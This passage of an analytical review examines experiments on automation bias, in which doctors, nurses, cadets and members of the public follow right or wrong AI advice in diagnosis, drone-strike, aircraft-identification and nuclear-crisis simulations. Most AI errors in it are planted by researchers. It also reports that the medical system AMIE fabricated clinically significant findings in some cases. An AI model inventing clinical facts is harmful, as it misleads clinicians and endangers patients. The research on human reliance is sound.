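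A much larger study with such a baseline, by Kücking and colleagues, gave 223 health professionals a simulated diagnosis task. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that correct AI advice made a right decision ten times as likely in that study, while wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below what people achieved unaided. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. Ten times the odds would, for example, raise accuracy from 50% to about 91%.

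Wrong advice can also mislead professionals when they think it comes from a person. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians identical wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. Sánchez reports that it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. Replacing a colleague's wrong advice with the same advice from software might therefore change little, unless the software is wrong more often or repeats its errors across many hospitals at once.

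### Physicians and language models

Imaging software typically gives a mark or a category, which a radiologist can check by looking at the image again. A language model gives a diagnosis with an argument for it, and checking the argument can take as much reasoning as making the diagnosis.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore a large language model's recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for one group and put clinically significant errors into three of the six for the other. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists the model as ChatGPT-4o. That model is now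 old, but its age matters little here because the researchers planted the errors.

The group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The group that received errors scored 14 percentage points lower, and its first-choice diagnoses were 18.3 points less accurate. The errors were in three of the six cases, and both groups had correct advice on the other three. If all six counted equally and the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

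The course did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. How much it helped is unknown, because everyone in the trial had taken it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14 points are the difference between scores with wrong advice and scores with good advice. Physicians working alone might have scored between the two groups, above both, or below both.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, followed this with a trial of 72 AI-trained physicians and six more cases. According to the registration entry, which Syfrah reproduces, the recommendations came from models such as ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw information about the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. This design isolates the effect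 of the added information but, like the first trial, cannot show whether physicians would do better without AI.

Researchers can also use mistakes a model makes on its own, since planted errors may be unusually easy or hard to spot. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) did this with 46 physicians, who gave 736 answers both unaided and with a model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

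The physicians were more likely to abandon a correct answer of their own when at least one cited source seemed to them to support the model's wrong answer. They kept their correct answer only 35% of the time in those cases, compared with 92% when no source seemed to support the model's answer. They also switched to correct advice more often when a source seemed to support it, 77% of the time compared with 34%. Answers with a supporting source may be more plausible to begin with, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

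Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used a design that separates an AI's influence on doctors from coincidental agreement. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background without showing the doctor anything.

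The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 assisted consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the error in 29 of those 51 (56.9%). In the unassisted consultations, where the assistant's suggestion was hidden, doctors made the same mistake as the assistant in 19 of 47 cases (40.4%). A study without this control group would have counted all 29 matches as doctors following wrong advice. Seeing the suggestion accounts for only the difference of about 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

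Overall, doctors included the right diagnosis among their three best guesses in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without. Most of the gain came from the hardest cases, and doctors did slightly better without AI on the easiest ones. Pinilla works for the company that makes the assistant. In both conditions, doctors also lacked the reference works they could consult in a real clinic, which may have made the assistant seem more helpful than it would be there.

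Studies also differ in what they count as harm. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first alone, then with ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, then with the model's reasoning as well. The suggestions helped the less experienced physicians but made no significant difference to specialists. When the right disease was missing from the list, physicians rarely improved, and reading the reasoning did not help. The researchers grouped unchanged answers with worse ones, but the list did not cause the mistake when a physician was already wrong before reading it.

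### Joint Activity Testing

Most of these experiments divide advice into right and wrong. Wrong advice can be slightly off or badly misleading, and people may cope with one better than the other. Joint Activity Testing gives people a range of difficult cases on which the AI performs well, poorly or somewhere in between, and measures how well the person and the AI do together at each level of AI performance. Its developers describe the method in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

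They tried it on 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. The researchers compared four conditions:

1. No AI assistance.
2. A predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention.
3. The patient's vital signs, with AI annotations marking the relevant data.
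4. Both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants performed well when their concern was high for patients who turned out to be emergencies and low for the rest. They did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

The score can fall by more than 100% because it measures how well the ratings separate the two kinds of patient. Suppose a nurse working alone gives emergencies an average rating of 8 and other patients an average of 4, a gap of 4 points. An improvement of 60% widens the gap to 6.4 points. A fall of 100% closes it, and a fall of 120% reverses it, so that the nurse worries more about the patients who are not in danger.

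Misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge even cases that they handled easily when working alone. The algorithm struggled with some of these cases, so the nurses and the algorithm had seemed able to cover for each other. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. The developers' further analysis suggested that participants were trying hard and had not knowingly left the decision to the algorithm, but could not reliably tell when it was wrong.

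The study used only ten cases, so the extreme results must rest on very few patients. The participants were overwhelmingly students. The figures for the most misleading predictions describe the worst of the range, not how often such predictions would occur. Even so, the method reveals effects that an average over all the cases would have hidden. AI Frontiers acknowledges that it is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and designing the cases takes expertise.

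### Evidence that advice helps

An AI system in a hospital should give correct advice far more often than the AI in a planted-error experiment does, and several trials have found that professionals make better decisions with such systems. One of the most realistic trials, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google built on a language model. It used the records of 107 real patients from a clinic for inherited heart disease. Two of nine general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with AMIE's report and a chat window, the other without. Specialists in inherited heart disease then graded the assessments without knowing which cardiologists had used AMIE.

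The graders found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. The graders preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%.

AMIE made some errors without anyone planting them. In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists reported that it had fabricated something likely to be clinically significant. In one case, AMIE described abnormal muscle tissue in a patient's heart that no imaging report mentioned, and corrected the error when the cardiologist asked about it. This count includes only the fabrications that the cardiologists noticed, so it cannot establish O'Sullivan and colleagues' conclusion that cardiologists usually catch them.

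The blind grading is better evidence. If a cardiologist missed a fabrication and it made the assessment wrong, that would count as an error as long as the grader recognised it, yet the assisted assessments had about half as many errors as the unassisted ones. The cardiologists could also check AMIE's advice against an independent source, much as Petrov could ask the radar operators. AMIE worked only from written test reports, while the cardiologists could open the original scans and heart tracings.

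Results for general diagnosis have improved over time. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Their median score was 76%, barely above the 74% for the others, while the model alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. They did not clearly do better than the AI alone. The laypeople who asked chatbots health questions in Bean and colleagues' experiment gained much less.

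The results that differ most from the planted-error experiments come from mammography. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each image, or to screening with AI support. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, and had 44% less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, a sign of missed cases, were no more common. Sánchez regards this as far stronger evidence than the small experiments on harm. He also warns that researchers usually design trials to detect benefit rather than harm, so the lack of strong evidence of harm does not prove safety.

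### Why the error rate decides the result

The mammography results are compatible, because the two studies exposed radiologists to very different amounts of wrong advice. Suppose the inexperienced readers in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues would have graded 70% of the images correctly without AI. This figure is invented, since nobody measured it. With 30% of the suggestions wrong, as in the main part of the experiment, their average accuracy is about 62%, so the AI makes them less accurate. If 5% were wrong, and the readers responded to correct and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would be about 77%, and the AI would help. The AI would neither help nor harm average accuracy if about 16% of its suggestions were wrong.

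This is the same break-even calculation as for wrongful actions, restated for accuracy. If the gain is the number of percentage points that correct advice adds to unaided accuracy, and the loss is the number that wrong advice takes away, then:

AI lowers accuracy when the share of wrong advice > gain / (gain + loss)

The consultations in Madrid allow a rough estimate of the break-even point. The counts that Cusacovich and colleagues published imply that when the assistant was right, doctors' first diagnosis was correct about 82% of the time if they saw its suggestion and 64% if they did not. When it was wrong, their first diagnosis was correct about 12% of the time if they saw the suggestion and 30% if they did not. The gain and the loss are both close to 18 points, so the break-even point is where about half the suggestions are wrong. The assistant was wrong in 36% of assisted consultations,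 so its suggestions made the doctors more accurate overall. If the researchers had planted errors until 60% of the suggestions were wrong, doctors with the same habits would have been less accurate with the assistant than without it.

In the nursing experiment, the loss from the most misleading predictions was nearly twice the gain from the best ones. If every prediction were as good or as misleading as these extremes, the system would do more harm than good only if more than about 36% of its predictions were misleading. Only a very poor system would mislead nurses that often, which helps to explain why trials of working systems tend to find a benefit on average.

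They also treat every mistake as equally serious. If losing a correct decision to bad advice did 100 times as much harm as gaining one did good, the break-even point for the Madrid doctors would fall from about 50% to about 1%.

Experiments that plant many errors overstate how often wrong advice would cause harm in practice, because a real system would make fewer errors. If they report accuracy separately for correct advice, wrong advice and no advice, a hospital can correct for this by using its own system's error rate. Separate reporting does not correct the opposite bias, which arises when participants notice so many errors that they trust the advice less.

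Trials that don't alter a system's error rate avoid both problems but can miss rare failures. If AMIE had a dangerous flaw that appeared in 1% of patients, there would be about a one in three chance that it appeared in none of the patients in a trial of 107.

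## Simulated strikes and nuclear crises with human participants

In the experiments that most closely resemble a catastrophic decision, people use advice from an AI system to decide whether to fire a missile, whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, or whether to launch a nuclear first strike. The deaths are imaginary, and most participants are students or members of the public.

### Drone strikes with random advice

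Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, built a simulated drone mission around a memory test. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol, said which symbol it had carried, and rated their confidence. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before choosing to fire a missile or withdraw. They did this for 12 sites and never learned whether their answers were right.

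The robot had introduced itself as a fallible system programmed to analyse such pictures, but it could not process images. It disagreed with half of each person's answers, whether or not they were correct. To make the task feel serious, the researchers showed participants photographs of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so that refusing to fire was not a safe choice.

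The first experiment used 135 university students, who worked with either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. The second used 423 American adults online. Some saw the humanoid, some saw a plain machine that had cameras and spoke, and some saw the same machine but read its verdicts in a text box.

| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
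| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Strike decisions that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot had disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants changed only about 1% to 2% of their answers when the robot agreed with them, so second thoughts alone cannot explain the reversals. Because the robot disagreed half the time, accuracy over all 12 sites must have fallen from 72% to about 63% among the students, and from 65% to about 53% among the online participants, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

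The reversal rates combine cases in which the robot happened to be right with cases in which it was wrong. If first answers were as accurate when the robot disagreed as they were overall, the students gave up a correct answer about 53% of the time and a wrong one about 72% of the time. The online participants gave up a correct answer about 70% of the time. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judging hotel reviews gave up a correct answer only 28% of the time, so telling participants that children might die did not obviously make them more independent. The tasks differ too much to support a stronger conclusion, since a review stays on the screen and the photographs disappeared within about five seconds.

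The robot's appearance mattered little, and its physical presence in the room made no difference to the students' decisions. Online, people reversed 65.1% of their answers when advice in a text box contradicted them, compared with 67.9% for the humanoid and 68.9% for the speaking machine. Plain text, which is how most decision-support software presents its output, had nearly as much effect as either machine.

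Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and in hindsight it was, because the advice was worthless. But deferring was more reasonable from the participants' position. The researchers had adjusted the task so that people would be unsure of their answers, and participants rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100. A computer that really could process images would also have remembered eight symbols easily. The reversal rates therefore measure how readily people defer when their own evidence is weak and they cannot check the adviser. An officer with a clear radar track might defer much less.

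Participants were also less willing to reverse their answer if they had first identified the people on the ground as civilians. The researchers suggest that bad advice may be less likely to persuade people to launch a strike than to persuade them against one.

### The same aircraft, a human analyst and an algorithm

The drone experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, made that comparison with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then judged ten more with some features hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

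After their first answer, participants usually got a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random. It came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. In the control condition, they got no recommendation and could not change their answer.

Participants switched answers in 23% of all rounds with advice, counting rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Because there were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, the adviser would contradict half of all first answers, however accurate those answers were. Participants therefore switched in at most about 46% of disagreements.

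Whether the adviser was human or artificial had no consistent effect. People switched more often for the human analyst when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for the algorithm when it was described as still in training. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points.

Horowitz and Kahn were more interested in what people knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into a single index and estimated how often people at each level would switch their answers after AI advice. The rate was 20% for those with the least background, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most. They argue that people with a little knowledge overestimate AI, while people with more know its limits. The curve fits that explanation, but the fall at the top is based on few people, since three quarters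 of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran up to 0.86. The rates also include switches to both right and wrong answers, so a lower rate is not necessarily better.

A more basic problem is that most participants were bad at the task. Without time pressure, they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing loses little by taking advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence about when people defer to an algorithm, but not about how well a competent operator would catch its errors.

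### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the nine-country survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public sample identified 52%.

The paper gives two sets of switching rates, neither of which measures mistakes. In its descriptive statistics, cadets switched in 14% of rounds with advice and the public in 23%. A later comparison gives rates of 6.5% and 11.6%, roughly half as high, and the paper does not explain the difference. In both sets, cadets switched about 60% as often as the public.

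The researchers measured mistakes in rounds where an AI gave the advice and the aircraft's features were visible enough for a careful person to check. A participant counted as following the advice only if they changed their answer to match it.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds in which the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
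| Did not switch when the advice was right, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The figures of 9.0% and 3.9% understate how easily people were misled, because in about half of those rounds the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The figures of 18.2% and 8.3% exclude those rounds and adjust for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. The cadets' advantage is therefore not simply due to being better at recognising aircraft, at least as far as the practice score measures that skill.

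Even those rates probably include people who had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice, and so had no need to switch. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, members of the public who started out right gave up the right answer about 35% of the time and cadets about 11% of the time, a wider gap than the published one.

The share who did not switch to right advice is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets were as averse as the public. But 702 people with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 45% of those rounds, would produce about 1,580 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 1,592, so it must include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the first answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected right advice.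 The figures of about 45% amount to roughly nine tenths of all the rounds with right advice, far too many to be genuine rejections by people who identified most of the aircraft correctly. The experiment is good evidence that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but very little evidence about whether they ignored right advice more often.

The reason the cadets performed better is also uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets responded sensibly to what they were told about the adviser, switching nearly twice as often when it was described as well tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still in training (4.6%). In the public sample, the description made almost no difference.

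But the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Three more years of seeing chatbots make plausible mistakes could make anyone more cautious, with or without military training. The researchers argue that the task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI had not changed much. The groups also differed in nationality and sex, and the cadets were the 45% of those invited who chose to take part, for a small amount of course credit. A control group of American civilian students in 2025 would have removed several of these doubts.

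### Refusing to strike

In newer work on military targeting, participants tended to reject AI advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a close replica of an AI decision-support system for choosing military targets. Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes an abstract, apparently from the same study, that reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations to the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

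This is consistent with the reluctance to kill in the drone experiments. It also makes it less likely that people defer to AI in all military decisions, which the 58% and 67% reversal rates might suggest. Participants weighing a strike on a crowded building have a moral reason to refuse, however accurate the system is, while those who have to remember a symbol have only a vague memory as a reason to reject the robot's answer.

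Whether such aversion saves lives depends on which advice people reject. If they reject advice to strike, fewer people will die when an AI system misidentifies a target. If they also reject advice to hold fire, more people will die, as in the *Vincennes* case. Experiments should therefore report four separate rejection rates, for right and wrong advice to strike and for right and wrong advice to hold fire, because their consequences are very different.

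### An AI warning of nuclear attack

Tao Burga's *AI-nuclear integration* describes an undergraduate thesis experiment that put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. Each participant worked through five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, and decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

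The control group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment, which they believed came from a language model trained on military data. Burga controlled the content of the assessments. One of these groups saw reasonable assessments in all four of the first crises, but the other saw one that rated a plainly low-risk crisis as very dangerous.

In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a preemptive strike. Its assessment was supposedly based only on the same 25 indicators that participants could read.

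| Group | Launched a nuclear strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

These percentages fit 3 launches among 34 people without AI, 11 among 35 with the reliable AI, and 4 among 44 with the AI that had failed. The first two groups differ by about 23 percentage points, but with so few people the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 5 to 40 points. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the advice increased launches, though it is much less certain that the increase was threefold.

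Burga's other results suggest that the AI's estimate of the danger could have led people to launch even without its recommendation to attack. Across all five crises, people's launch decisions closely followed their own estimates of the danger, and they became more likely than not to launch once they put the chance of an attack at around 61%. The AI put it at 67%, so someone who accepted that figure would usually have launched without the recommendation. The experiment cannot separate the two influences, because every participant who saw an AI assessment in the last crisis saw both the probability and the recommendation. Showing some people only the probability would test whether preventing AI systems from recommending attacks is a sufficient safeguard, or whether a high number is dangerous by itself.

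The results also depend on a single test scenario. Indicators that look harmless to the researcher may leave a participant in doubt, and the more doubt there is, the more an adviser can contribute. A stronger version would use several final crises, ranging from ones where the data clearly contradict the warning to ones where the data are ambiguous. In addition, 68% of participants said they had no significant relevant expertise.

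The experiment also had no group that received the same warning from a human adviser, as Burga acknowledges. An analyst who had been right four times in a row might well have swayed people just as much, since the public in the aircraft experiment did not consistently prefer the algorithm to the analyst. If so, the launches would be evidence of trust in a good record rather than in AI specifically, and any safeguard would have to apply to warnings from people as well as machines.

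Participants who had seen the AI fail launched about as rarely as participants without the AI. Burga concludes that experiencing a failure in training could protect operators. That is plausible, but the failure these participants saw was a false alarm, the same kind of error as in the final test, and it came at most four crises earlier. No crisis tested whether they would still believe a correct warning, so they may have learned to compare the AI's assessment with the data or simply stopped listening to it.

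The direction of the effect may carry over to a real crisis, but the rates will not. Nearly 9% of the people without AI started a nuclear war over data that did not look alarming, whereas no government has launched a nuclear weapon in response to any of the false alarms since 1945. If 8.8% and 31.4% were realistic rates, then by the break-even calculation given earlier, an AI system could wrongly recommend a strike in as many as 28% of false alarms before it was certain to do more harm than good. Nobody would accept such a system. The threshold is that high only because people in an online simulation launch so easily.

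Besides the opposing effects of high stakes and stress, Burga says the effect could be smaller in reality because leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. It could also be larger, because the AI might be summarising thousands of indicators that no person could check, and leaders might have relied on it for years rather than for four short exercises.

### After three months with the same adviser

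One experiment has tested advice from advisers that participants had known for much longer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with an adviser for three months in a course on military strategy. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 randomly chosen cadets and a person for the other 21. The robot and human advisers did the same work in command-and-control exercises, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

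The cadets then faced a hypothetical war with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill about 6 million people, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, which would kill about 4 million. After the cadets had chosen, their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant letting the civilians die. It then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead.

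The first recommendation changed the choices of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser, or about 48% of each group. With groups this small, the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points. Of the 30 cadets who changed, 28 changed again after the opposite recommendation. About two thirds of all the cadets ended with their original choice. Of the rest, 19 ended with a choice that gave more protection to civilians than their original one, and only one ended with a choice that gave less.

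This dilemma has no correct answer, so the experiment measures how much the advice influenced the cadets, not whether it led them into error. It also had no control group that answered the question three times without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Even so, half of the cadets changed a decision about millions of deaths after a single written recommendation. Most of this influence disappeared as soon as they received the opposite advice, but in a real crisis that advice may never arrive, or may arrive after the order has gone out.

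The cadets' written explanations did not match their behaviour very well. Several cadets advised by a robot doubted its authority on moral questions, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But the cadets with robot advisers changed their choices as often as those with human advisers.

### Officers and officials

No published experiment appears to have randomly given AI advice to some senior decision-makers and withheld it from others. Kahn and colleagues describe their May 2026 study as the first experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but its participants were cadets in their early twenties.

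Experienced people have taken part in crisis games about AI, but those games did not test how much players rely on AI advice. *Algorithmic Stability*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes randomised crisis simulations in 2023 for players with at least ten years of national security experience. The researchers varied what players knew about a rival power's use of AI, not whether the players themselves received AI advice. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 214 national security experts decided how to use AI-enabled weapons in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives dealt with a simulated Arctic conflict in which an AI system played Russia rather than advising them.

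*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop by the European Leadership Network, a think tank that works on defence and nuclear policy. Participants took part in a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. They came from the organisation's network of younger professionals and included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. They accepted the AI's output when it supported what they already believed and dismissed it when it did not. Confident speakers often influenced the outcome more than the data did.

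The organisers wanted to provoke reflection rather than measure an effect, so they did not compare groups with and without AI. Their observation also seems to conflict with the drone experiments, in which most people gave up their answer when the robot disagreed. A likely reason is that experts bring firm views to a crisis, while someone trying to remember a symbol has no such views. Among both the students and the online participants, those who gave up an answer had been less confident in it (about 50 out of 100) than those who kept it (about 66).

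For people with firm views, the greater danger may be an adviser that agrees with them. In the drone experiments, participants who kept their answer after the robot endorsed it became about 16 points more confident in it, although the endorsement was random. A group of officials already inclined to strike could gain the same false reassurance from an AI system that agrees with them.

*Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a paper for a British international studies conference in June, argues that AI advice may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression by speeding up their decisions and making uncertain situations look certain. It draws on behavioural theory and reported uses of AI for targeting in Gaza and Ukraine. An experiment could test this hypothesis, but the paper's abstract does not describe one.

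The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) argues for using experimental war games to study how decision-support AI might affect a nuclear crisis. The CSIS games show that researchers can recruit experienced players and randomly assign them to conditions. Recruiting enough of them is the greater obstacle. A study would need about 45 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Burga's experiment. If officials decided in teams of five, as they might in a real crisis, comparing teams with and without AI would take about 450 officials. Detecting a rise in wrongful launches from 1% to 3% would take more than 750 decisions in each group, or over 7,500 officials, which is probably more than any government has in the relevant posts.

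## What makes people follow wrong advice more or less

Researchers are unlikely to get thousands of officials for an experiment on nuclear launches, so they study ordinary people instead. They change the conditions under which people receive advice, such as the money at stake or the wording of a warning, and measure how often people follow wrong advice. An effect that recurs across different tasks is more likely to hold in a real crisis than one found in a single task.

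### Higher stakes

If people check advice more carefully when mistakes have consequences for them, low-stakes experiments overstate how often they would follow wrong advice in a crisis. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, as part of five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose details that the language model giving the advice, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, which is the nearest equivalent to a commander waiting for more information.

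In the first two experiments, which involved no money, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. People who could consult the AI declined only 6% and 3%. In a third experiment, access to the AI lowered the share of correct answers among unpaid participants from 28% to 10%, but raised their average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The published shares of correct and declined answers imply the following shares of wrong answers:

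| How people got advice and learned the payment rule | No AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, no payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, rule explained once | 55% | 46% | 89% | 81% |
| Advice on request, reminder with every question | 40% | 32% | 87% | 76% |
| Advice shown automatically, reminder with every question | 38% | 34% | 92% | 79% |

Payment reduced wrong answers among people with AI by 8 to 13 percentage points, but they still gave roughly twice as many wrong answers as people without it. In the experiment with reminders and advice on request, paid participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. Answering was worthwhile only for someone at least 50% likely to be right, but paid participants with AI in that experiment got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong. That works out to an average loss of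 36 cents, compared with no loss if they had declined every question.

The results from Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people who are shown an answer stop asking whether they know enough to give one. The results are weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that people could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. They base this claim on the advice being nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know that, and anyone used to getting good answers from a chatbot had some reason to expect another.

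In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion from weaker data. They asked crowdworkers to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. One group expected flat pay. The researchers told the other group that each error on half the reviews would cost them 80 cents of a $2 bonus, and each error on the rest would cost them 10 cents of a $1 bonus.

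With 80 cents at stake, people switched to right advice more often than those on flat pay, but were no better at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong. With 10 cents at stake, they were worse at this than those on flat pay. The paper's abstract compares the 80-cent reviews with the 10-cent ones, which makes high stakes appear to protect people from wrong advice. The analysis covered only 85 people, and their final answers were right about 49% of the time, no better than guessing, so they had little basis for telling good advice from bad.

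Higher stakes therefore reduced reliance on wrong advice somewhat in one set of experiments and not at all in the other. The most anyone could lose was $2.80, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of larger stakes is unknown. Participants in their experiments could also decline without penalty, whereas an officer who waits during a real attack may lose the chance to respond. Responsibility can also make reliance worse. Haduong and Smith cite a survey by Gazit and colleagues in which business managers under pressure of responsibility relied on AI less appropriately, although the managers only reported what they would do.

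### Reliable systems

As an AI system makes fewer errors, people may become worse at catching the ones that remain. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review, reports that consistently accurate systems produce more automation bias than systems whose accuracy varies.

One likely reason is that checking a reliable system rarely finds an error. If each check takes a minute and the system is wrong once in 20 recommendations, a careful user finds an error about every 20 minutes. If it is wrong once in 1,000, finding an error takes nearly 17 hours of checking. When a system's accuracy varies, users see regular reminders that it can fail.

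Trust in AI advice is most dangerous when a reliable system is used in conditions it was not built for. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes how such a system may keep making confident predictions about unfamiliar kinds of cases, while a busy clinician who has learned to trust it stops considering alternatives. Most experiments on AI advice last under an hour and include many planted errors, so they cannot reproduce trust built up over years.

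Researchers used to think automation bias arose mainly when people were doing several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera's review also found it in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis in which the machine's answer was hard to check. They suggest that the bias depends on how much mental effort a decision takes, and that reducing the effort might reduce the bias. The evidence for this is uneven. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports an experiment in which people missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged and acted on incorrect alerts, but neither more complex tasks nor interruptions made these mistakes more common. Few of the studies Lyell and Coiera reviewed tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

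### Skill after long use

People who depend on an adviser for years may also lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors and 1,443 procedures. When the doctors worked without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

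The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. If each period had about half the procedures, the margin of error on the fall would be roughly 4.5 percentage points either way, even before allowing for differences between the doctors. Sánchez found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

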